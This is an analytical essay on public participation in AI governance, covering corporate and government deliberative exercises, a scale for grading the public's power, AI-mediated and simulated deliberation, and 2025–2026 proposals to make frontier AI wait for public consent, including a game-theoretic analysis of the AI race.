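OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports the company's own survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own languages. The survey concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, but participants did not read that document. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained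 their rankings.

An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, which may account for some of the agreement regardless of the Model Spec's content.

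Researchers used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a model searched the rankings for patterns, drafted changes, and tested which brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses, wrote proposals, and used a model to check whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed.

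OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not ask participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant. Participants did not discuss the answers together or weigh one principle against another, and OpenAI did not collect opinions a second time to see whether they had changed. The company acknowledged most of these limits, as well as the doubt that a partly automated process could provide enough legitimacy.

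### Stanford's deliberative polls

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses deliberative polls, which involve more discussion. A representative sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, talks in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. Some polls also have a control group that answers both surveys without deliberating, which helps show whether opinions would have changed anyway.

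Meta worked with the lab on a forum about AI chatbots in October 2023. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) found in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that differences of opinion generally narrowed after deliberation between people who had used chatbots and those who had not.

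The next forum on AI, in October 2024, was about AI agents. About 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports a control group of 1,033. Participants considered 19 proposals. They wanted agents to ask before remembering personal preferences and to be open about the tasks they carried out.

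Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that, after deliberating, fewer participants agreed that AI would make people less lonely, and more agreed that agents help people be creative. In several countries, participants became considerably more positive about AI's benefits. The share of participants in Turkey who had used AI rose from nearly 70 to 84 per cent. People may simply have learned what the tools could do, but a company that sells AI products also benefits from a result like this.

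In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held what it called the first industry-wide forum, with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* says that 503 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States and India, deliberated on an online platform with AI assistance. Academics and nonprofit groups checked the briefing material for balance. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions were how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them.

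Participants were happy to give agents low-risk and repetitive tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. In discussion they became more open to riskier uses if, for example, the agent had to get approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing them from a person's location or language. Executives from Cohere and Meta praised the forum, but neither account describes a resulting product decision or a commitment to act on the findings. The lab planned another forum, with more companies, for later in 2026.

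### Two government exercises

In March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, asking how the government should deal with false information and fraud online. Many fraudulent advertisements used AI-generated images of well-known people. The ministry selected a group of about 450 volunteers that mirrored the population. They met online for a day in groups of about ten, on Stanford's platform. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists the event as a deliberative poll on using AI to improve information integrity.

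The groups discussed measures such as requiring advertisers to prove who they are and making platforms share liability for victims' losses. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, later said that more than 85 per cent of participants supported the package. That figure measures final support and does not show how many people changed their minds. In July 2024 Taiwan's legislature passed a fraud law that included both measures. Fraud was already a major political issue, so the government would probably have acted anyway, but the assembly showed that strict rules for platforms had wide support.

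The Belgian government held a smaller exercise in Brussels while it chaired the Council of the European Union in early 2024. It chose 60 residents by lot, and they spent three weekends learning about AI and discussing what the EU should do. They wrote a report of shared recommendations instead of being polled before and after. Belgium presented the report as a contribution to the EU's priorities for the following five years. By then, negotiators had already agreed the main terms of the EU's AI Act, so the panel came too late to influence them.

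### Grading how much power the public received

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for comparing such exercises. The scale resembles the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, and runs from a company deciding alone to a public system that controls a whole area of decisions.

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the company or government decides alone |
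| L1 | Advises the sponsor, which chooses when to ask and what to ask about |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the sponsor changes or vetoes it under rules set beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision, as long as it is feasible |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically under set conditions, for example before each new model is deployed |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place, under a system of checks and balances |

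Ovadya and colleagues grade Collective Constitutional AI at L1. It was above L0 because the public's votes influenced the training of a model. To reach L2, the participants would have needed to produce rules that took effect unless Anthropic rejected them under criteria it had already fixed. The researchers set criteria in advance for removing unsuitable statements, but Anthropic had none for merging and rewriting the rest, or for accepting the finished constitution.

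The same process would have been L2 if Anthropic had fixed those criteria beforehand, and L3 if it had also promised to adopt the result. For the process to reach L4, Anthropic would have had to commit to repeating it whenever a certain event occurred.

Ovadya and colleagues also place Meta's forums at L1. By the same test, OpenAI's 2025 survey, the industry-wide forum and the two government exercises are at L1 too.

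| Exercise | Participants | What the sponsor did with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 | Trained a research model; used one principle in released models |
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | About 450 | Passed a fraud law with similar measures |
| Belgium's panel, 2024 | 60 | Presented the report to other EU governments and institutions |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | About 1,000 | Adopted some changes to the Model Spec after internal review |
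| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | 503 | Announced no specific change |

The scale measures formal power, which can differ from influence. Taiwan's participants had no more formal power than the people who answered OpenAI's survey, yet a law followed within months, probably because elected politicians had something to gain from acting on a popular recommendation. A company has less to gain if the recommendation would delay a product.

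A process can also reach a high level without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board, a group of experts and public figures, makes binding decisions about individual posts. Ovadya and colleagues grade this power L4, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. The researchers therefore also assess whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the sponsor can legally bind itself, and whether outsiders can hold it to its promises. Giving a badly informed panel binding power could be worse than asking it for advice.

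### Was anybody asked whether to build?

The sponsors of these exercises asked how a model should behave or how people should use it, but seldom whether anyone should build it. Collective Constitutional AI gathered public input on rules for a chatbot, OpenAI asked people to rank a chatbot's answers, and the sponsors of the industry-wide forum assumed that companies would sell agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the forum dealt with questions the industry was already considering.

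*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a poll that is a partial exception. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from a Colorado law on AI in employment, health care and housing, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants considered legal duties for developers, not just product features. But the law covers software that makes predictions and decisions about people, and the poll did not cover the general-purpose models that might become transformative.

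South Korea has held a deliberative poll on whether to build a technology, though it concerned nuclear power rather than AI. In 2017 the government paused construction of two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked a randomly selected panel whether to finish them. President Moon Jae-in, who had campaigned against the reactors, promised to respect the panel's answer. The members studied material from both sides and then deliberated for three days. Of the 471 who completed the process, 59.5 per cent chose to resume construction, and the government did so.

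More than a third of the panel had been undecided at the start, and almost everyone had a view by the end. Among people who had chosen a side, support for resuming rose only from 57.0 to 59.2 per cent between the first survey and a comparable question in the last one. The process helped undecided people form a view more than it converted opponents. It also shows that ordinary residents can decide a technical, expensive and divisive question, as the Cambridge board had done on a smaller scale.

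An untrained frontier model would be harder to put to such a panel than two reactors were, because the reactors were of a known type and the government had the power to stop them. That difficulty does not explain why companies have left simpler questions about release out of their public input processes. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a democratic process could help decide what safety thresholds a model must meet before deployment. OpenAI's leaders decided the thresholds for Astra on their own.

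### The Habermas Machine

Deliberation is expensive, and citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*. AI could translate for members, summarize thousands of comments and keep discussions civil at little extra cost per person. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to stay out of formal decisions, because people benefit from having to understand and answer one another.

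The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of statements, perhaps 32, that might express the group's common ground.
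3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines these predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the members the leading drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves and criticize the winner. The system writes revised versions, and they vote again.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The original experiments, published in *Science* in 2024, involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead. The machine's greater advantage was speed, since it needed seconds and the mediators needed several minutes. Groups were also less divided after the process, and the team found similar results in a representative British sample.

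The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to the machine's success. It also lets the designers choose how to treat minorities by changing the rule that combines the rankings. In the experiments, the first statements gave majority and minority opinions roughly proportional weight, but the revised statements gave minorities more than their share. Some people would welcome that and others would call it unfair, so a group that used the machine for a real decision would have to decide beforehand how much weight minority opinions should get.

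Participants cannot easily check why a language model chose particular words, and Tessler and colleagues accept that this could undermine trust. People may also endorse a statement because it is vague. The experiment measured how much participants liked the statements, which does not reliably show whether a group has judged a dangerous technology correctly.

### Simulated participants

Some researchers have gone further and replaced people with AI agents. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this against the Korean reactor poll, where the real answers are known. It used records from the poll's first survey to create 498 simulated citizens for each of several language models. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated for three rounds. They reproduced neither the real panel's starting opinions nor its later changes. Debating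 also did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than reasoning alone did.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace an assembly with a simulation. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) describes a poll of 1,000 simulated residents about a proposed data centre, which produced lists of concerns about electricity bills and the environment. The researchers compared the results with a survey of real people but warned that the methods differed too much for a direct numerical comparison. A developer could use such a poll to find objections it had overlooked, but could not honestly claim that residents had agreed to the project.

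Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a less drastic idea, in which an agent interviews a real person and then speaks for them in a discussion with other agents. 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. On a ten-point scale, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for joining a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 for sending an agent to represent them, and 6.1 for giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy.

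Sending an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and taking part in person on one questionnaire, and about half of it on the ten-point scale. The other members of each discussion were always AI agents, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people would feel about missing a conversation with other people.

In almost 6,000 further discussions between agents, agents that wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later had more influence on the final budget. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those based on four other models. Someone who knew how to instruct an agent, or could pay for a better one, might therefore have more influence than other citizens. Four-fifths of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

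Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss confidential information that companies and governments cannot share with the public. This might help with the information hazards that make it hard to consult people about weapons. But the person an agent represents would not know what it had read and could not judge whether it had argued well.

### Consensus and the questions left over

All these methods make it easier to find agreement than to settle disagreement. Huang and colleagues kept the statements that both opinion groups liked, and OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared. Huang and colleagues also measured each statement's polarization as 1 minus the difference between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. The score is 0 if everyone votes the same way and 1 if the votes split evenly. The median statement scored 0.25, which they took to mean that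 people broadly agree about how chatbots should behave.

This agreement comes partly from the kind of statement people voted on, since hardly anyone objects to an AI being respectful. It is harder to decide what an AI should do when respect conflicts with honesty, and Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model. When a process drops divisive statements, the public decides only what it already agrees on, and the company decides the rest. A constitution could instead record the disagreement, or a company could offer several defaults, an option OpenAI has said it may explore.

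### Dependence on the companies

In most of these exercises, the company whose products people were discussing also chose the question and decided what to do with the answer. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) argues that a few private firms are in effect writing the rules for American political life. A company that consults 1,000 people about those rules still has the power to write them. Even Siu (2025), who helps run Stanford's forums, says in *Let the Public Govern AI* that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants public input built into the governance of technology.

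It is better for a company to ask for public input than not to, but it can stop asking when the answers become inconvenient. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is still investing in collective alignment, but this is a non-binding statement of intent.

Independent organizers would help. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either industry or the federal government to set limits on AI. A permanent body could also choose its own subjects, as the citizens' council in German-speaking Belgium already does. It could then ask about development or release, whether or not the companies wanted to.

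Some critics doubt that people chosen by lot have any right to decide for others. Hélène Landemore argues for replacing elected politicians with citizens chosen this way, and *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review in The Nation, argues that her plan would make democracy undemocratic. The objection has some force because other citizens cannot vote out the members of an assembly chosen by lot. It is weaker if elected legislators create the assembly, define its powers and can abolish it.

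### A council to choose constitutions

In June 2026 the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed a People's AI Constitution Council in his Tech Policy Press article *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. The council's 100 members would be randomly chosen citizens who serve for two years. They would select three constitutions for AI models, and a company that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of them.

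The council would therefore not need general power over the industry. A company could refuse all three constitutions and still sell to private customers, but it would lose the government's business. If Congress or an agency made the council's choice binding, it would be about L3 for federal purchasing on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues. Offering three constitutions instead of one would also leave some room for disagreement about values.

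In *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, Frazier and Reddie (2026) explain why government purchases of AI deserve special attention. California has given its employees an AI assistant, North Dakota's legislative staff use AI to summarize bills, and the Los Angeles Superior Court has hired an AI company to help with research and drafting. A person with a case before a court usually cannot switch to a different court the way a customer who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another.

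The plan needs a reliable way to tell whether a model follows its constitution. Frazier gives a role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, but researchers are still working out how to measure this. The outcome would also depend heavily on who drafted the constitutions the council chose from. If the companies wrote them all, the council could choose only among options the companies already found acceptable.

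A dispute earlier in 2026 shows how forcefully a government can use its purchasing power. Raul (2026) describes in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* how the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and tried to stop federal agencies and contractors from using Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Raul signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, so he is not neutral.

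Anthropic sued instead of giving up its restrictions, so even a severe threat to a company's government business may not change its behaviour. The administration had used its purchasing power to demand fewer restrictions, and a future government could put similar pressure on the council. Since a constitution governs only how a model behaves, a company could comply with the council's choice and still train any model it liked.

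## Proposals to make frontier AI wait for public consent, 2025 to 2026

When AI companies consulted the public between 2023 and 2025, they mostly asked how their models should behave. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a short statement calling for public support to be a condition for building superintelligence at all. Within a year the heads of the largest AI companies were discussing a slowdown, and the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI. Those discussions were about coordination between companies and governments, and had little to do with public consent.

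### The Statement on Superintelligence

The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They want it to stay in force until two conditions hold:

1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

Nobody had yet built a superintelligence, so the prohibition would have left existing chatbots alone.

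The signatories came from different fields and political camps. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry. Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon also signed. More than 100,000 people added their names over the following months. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not sign.

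Because both conditions must hold, neither voters nor scientists could approve a system without the other group's agreement. Russell's description of the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures, rather than a ban in the usual sense, fits only the first condition. Under the second, people could refuse a superintelligence that every expert considered safe, perhaps because they did not want to lose their jobs to it.

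The first condition was far from being met. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that scientists could hardly agree that superintelligence was safe before anyone had built it. Someone would therefore need permission to do the research, and he feared this would lead to a government-controlled monopoly. Supporters can reply that scientists learn a lot from weaker systems. Biologists can similarly study how immune cells react to mirror molecules without making a mirror bacterium.

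The comparison is imperfect because biologists know which steps would produce a living mirror cell, while AI developers cannot be sure what a model will be able to do before they train it. A working prohibition would therefore have to restrict something inspectors can check in advance, such as the computing power used in training, and somebody would have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved. The statement is a few lines long and does not address these problems.

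### What would count as buy-in?

The signatories also did not say how to measure public buy-in. A government applying the condition would have to decide whose support counts, what to ask them and how large a majority is enough.

The choice of electorate could easily change the result. In a 25-country survey that Pew Research Center reported in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. Pew did not survey China, whose consent would matter as much as any other country's.

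It is also unclear how large a majority would count as "strong". South Korea finished building two nuclear reactors after 59.5 per cent of a randomly selected panel voted to continue. If the same share of humanity accepted a superintelligence, more than three billion people would be exposed to a danger they had refused.

People also need a specific proposal to consent to. A voter could reasonably judge a particular system if she knew the experts' estimates of the risk and the plan for sharing the profits, but if she approved "superintelligence" in general, the developer could fill in those details afterwards. She would also need a chance to change her mind before the irreversible step, since withdrawing consent would be useless once the system had escaped human control.

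### How wording changes the polls

Opinion polls are the cheapest evidence about public support. The following four all used samples of at least 2,000 people.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the campaign group ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should developers have to prove that AI is safe before releasing it? | 87% yes |
| | | Should the law ban the development of "smarter-than-human" AI? | 60% yes |
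| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, April to May 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 American adults | Are you more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI? | 50% concerned, 10% excited |
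| Future of Life Institute, September to October 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% for fast development without regulation |

The same people answered both British questions, so the difference between the results does not come from comparing different samples. At least 27 per cent of them wanted proof of safety but did not support a ban on smarter-than-human AI. A campaigner who cites the figure for proof of safety as support for a ban overstates that support by 27 percentage points.

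The Future of Life Institute's figure of 64 per cent combines two groups who disagree about the statement's central question. Some would accept superhuman AI once it was proved safe, and the others would never accept it. The total is good evidence that in 2025 most Americans did not support building it, but it does not show how many could ever be persuaded. The institute was also campaigning for the prohibition, as ControlAI was in Britain, and a sponsor's choice of questions can affect a poll's results.

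Gallup's question is fairer in one respect, because it gives a drawback for each option. But none of the questions in the table mentions China, and the main argument against slowing down is that China would not. Most of Gallup's respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. People can consistently support both slowing down and keeping a US lead if they are not asked to choose between them.

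Later surveys found the same demand for rules and little agreement about who should write them. Rose reports that nearly eight in ten Americans consider it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but that Democrats and independents were much less willing than Republicans to trust the federal government to do so. Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling gives only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals. A poll can therefore show more easily that buy-in is missing than that it exists.

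### "Pacing the Frontier"

At the end of July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to back international work on the technical and political means "to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, read out this central request in a talk recorded in SayIt's *2026 07 31 civic wave* (2026). More than 1,300 employees of leading companies called for this kind of international action, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the letter.

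The letter's signatories wanted governments to be able to slow development, and left open when they should do it. This request is more modest than a call for a slowdown, which is how people often describe the letter. Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, the letter contains no condition about public support.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay of about 3,800 words, "We Must Pace the Frontier". A few days earlier a researcher named Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, writing that the companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, Amodei wrote that he had become convinced that investment in preventing risks was no longer enough. He proposed three steps:

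1. Companies give independent evaluators continuous access to their systems, much like the access employees have.
2. The industry coordinates on shared safety limits.
3. Governments coordinate internationally.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Within hours OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs a competing company, wrote "Dario is right." Outside evaluators could give the public better information, but the companies did not promise to stop if the evaluators or the public objected.

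It is also unclear what "pacing" would mean in practice. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast recorded that month, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause" as a goal. If he is right, two companies could each believe they were keeping an agreement and suspect the other of breaking it. A limit on computing power would be easier to measure than a limit on abilities, but would miss improvements from better software.

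### How governments replied

According to ChinaTalk's hosts, President Trump called the campaign a conspiracy. They also discussed a reply from the investor David Sacks, whether ordinary product liability would be enough to control the companies, and what cancer treatments might be lost to an 18-month pause. At the end of September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls.

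Some British legislators went much further. More than 70 MPs and peers urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a law against developing superintelligence and to seek an international agreement. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that governments become more willing to accept economic costs once they see AI as a security problem. That may help people who want restrictions, but it could reduce the public's role. Security agencies made most of the decisions about the atomic bomb and kept nearly everyone else from knowing about them.

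In November the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reports that she was responding to Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, who had written that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the industry would probably have to leave its default path. Geoffrey Hinton had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

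Talks between the United States and China moved faster than legislation:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 21 September | American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations |
| 25–26 September | The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| 10–11 November | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun |
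| 19 November | Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI |

The name of the U.S.-China "super intelligence" dialogue is misleading because Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. The two governments were therefore not necessarily discussing the systems that the Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit. In China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the Chinese state news agency called the first exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported the September agreement.

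Bessent told a New York audience in November that the United States and China expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that each country could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* gives a similar account and adds that he had no illusions about the competition between them.

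*Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting, Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. These are useful first steps, since a warning could prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But neither government announced that it would slow down or said how it would check the other's promise about military decisions.

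### A global assembly to set the pace

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published on 23 September 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly to help decide how fast the most powerful AI systems should advance. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

Landemore and Tang see a race between companies inside a race between countries. American companies say they cannot slow down because China would win, and each government fears that restraint would give the other an advantage. If the international race ended, the companies would lose their best excuse. Landemore and Tang think ending it requires assuring each side that the others are keeping to the agreed pace, through verification and a witness whom everyone believes. They do not think it requires a world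 government.

The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could do part of the verification, because they would see inside the companies' systems. But the companies choose these evaluators and define the risk thresholds. Chinese and American officials would have little reason to trust an inspector chosen by a company from the other country. A body that belonged to neither side might be more credible.

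An assembly chosen by lot could not detect a secret training run itself, so it would depend on technical inspectors with access to data centres, records of chip sales and the models. The assembly could appoint these inspectors, question them in public, and decide what level of risk they should report. Both governments would still have to admit the inspectors, the same obstacle that defeated American and Soviet plans for atomic energy in 1946.

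Tang doesn't want all AI to slow down. In an interview two days before the essay appeared, summarized in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), she compared AI tools to vehicles ranging from bicycles to rockets. In her view, translation is known to be safe and should speed up, while computing power intended for systems beyond human understanding should go to safer uses. This makes the proposal less restrictive than a general pause, but the assembly would have to decide which systems are safe enough to speed up, which is difficult when the same general-purpose model can translate a letter and attack a computer network.

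### Who would sit?

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) set out the idea of a global assembly on AI before the 2026 essay. Their article on the AI revolution, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, cited traditions of public decision-making from Swiss open-air assemblies to Brazilian participatory budgeting. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang described three parts: randomly selected people would deliberate online and in person, open local meetings would let everyone else contribute, and some form of direct democracy would complete the process.

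Tang said there that 1,000 people chosen at random tend to reach the same conclusion as 10,000 or 100,000. This is roughly right statistically, since a random sample of 1,000 will usually fall within about 3 percentage points of the true figure on a question that divides the world evenly. The claim is less certain for deliberation, where the result also depends on the briefing material and the moderators.

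An assembly of 100 that mirrored the world's population would have about four Americans, 17 Chinese and 18 Indians. That is fair if every person's life counts equally, but the US government might not accept a limit on American companies from a body with so few Americans. The Chinese government might object to citizens it had not chosen speaking freely about a strategic technology. If Chinese members feared the consequences at home of criticizing their government, other countries would doubt that the assembly was independent.

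### The faster plan and its rivals

A month before the joint essay, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed something that could start sooner. It has three tiers:

- *Mass consultation.* Chatbots with hundreds of millions of users ask people what AI should do for them and what nobody should ever let it do. AI models turn the answers into an interim draft within months, with separate results for each region.
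- *Online deliberation.* People from around the world discuss the draft with one another, helped by AI facilitators, and correct it.
- *Assemblies.* Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their conclusions to a global assembly. It can ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

Landemore would prefer to begin with years of in-person meetings, but thinks there may not be time. She suggests the United Nations as the natural convener of the last stage. The resulting global constitution for AI would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke although no court can enforce it. She acknowledges that many signatories violate the declaration every day.

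She also acknowledges that the first tier would reach an unrepresentative part of humanity and that AI models are not neutral summarizers. *The Economist* compared 25 models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or individualist than any of those societies. OpenAI also does not offer ChatGPT in China, so unless Chinese companies ran the same consultation, the first draft would leave out most people in one of the two countries that matter most for pacing.

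Her two proposals are in some tension. In August she wanted AI companies to run the first stage because nobody else has the reach, but the September assembly is supposed to be independent of those companies. The plans could fit together if the companies only collected answers and an independent body chose the questions and published the raw results.

Campaigners had already worked out several alternatives. In *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* (2024), Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public influence over data and AI, and the Iswe Foundation described five designs. They suit the pacing problem to different degrees:

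| Design | Usefulness for deciding the pace of frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Citizens review AI summits and scientific reports | Easy to attach to existing talks, but officials keep the agenda |
| An independent global assembly on AI | Closest to the plan of Landemore and Tang; needs money and recognition from governments |
| Dialogues spread across many countries | Reach more people, but may produce conflicting answers |
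| A collective intelligence process that uses technology | Fast and large, like Landemore's first tier; participants may hardly deliberate |
| AI as a topic in other deliberative processes | Cheap, but leaves little time for a difficult subject |

The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make both community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. Connected by Data provides the campaign's interim secretariat, and supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and organizations in India, Uganda and Morocco.

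The Citizens' Track is more likely than Landemore and Tang's assembly to exist in a few years, because it needs less from governments. A community can hold a meeting without permission, and diplomats can add a public session to a conference. For the same reason, the Citizens' Track would do less to stop a dangerous training run. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hope that an assembly that informs millions of people could weaken national rivalry. That is possible over many years, but they note that the assembly being set up at the time would start with climate change.

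### Is the race a stag hunt?

Landemore and Tang's plan depends on their claim that the AI race is what game theorists call a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, so promises are worthless without enforcement. The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter would rather have the stag, and goes after the hare only if he expects the others to leave.

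Some invented numbers make the claim easier to test. Suppose that a country gets the following payoffs, where pacing means developing AI slowly enough to make it safe:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival paces. The expected value of pacing is 4*p*, and the expected value of racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Pacing is therefore better only if *p* is greater than 2/3. A government that is 60 per cent sure its rival will pace should race, even though both countries would be better off if both paced.

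Trust is harder with more rivals. If five rivals decide independently and any one of them can ruin the agreement by breaking it, the chance that all five keep it must exceed 2/3. Each must therefore keep it with a probability above the fifth root of 2/3, or about 92 per cent. The requirement is less strict if the rivals tend to keep or break agreements together.

Verification makes cheating less attractive, which raises *p*. It also limits the loss to a country that keeps its word, because early warning lets it catch up. If pacing while the other side races is worth 1 instead of 0, a government needs to be only 50 per cent sure that a single rival will also pace, or 87 per cent sure of each of five rivals. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would provide this warning only if it also covered training runs.

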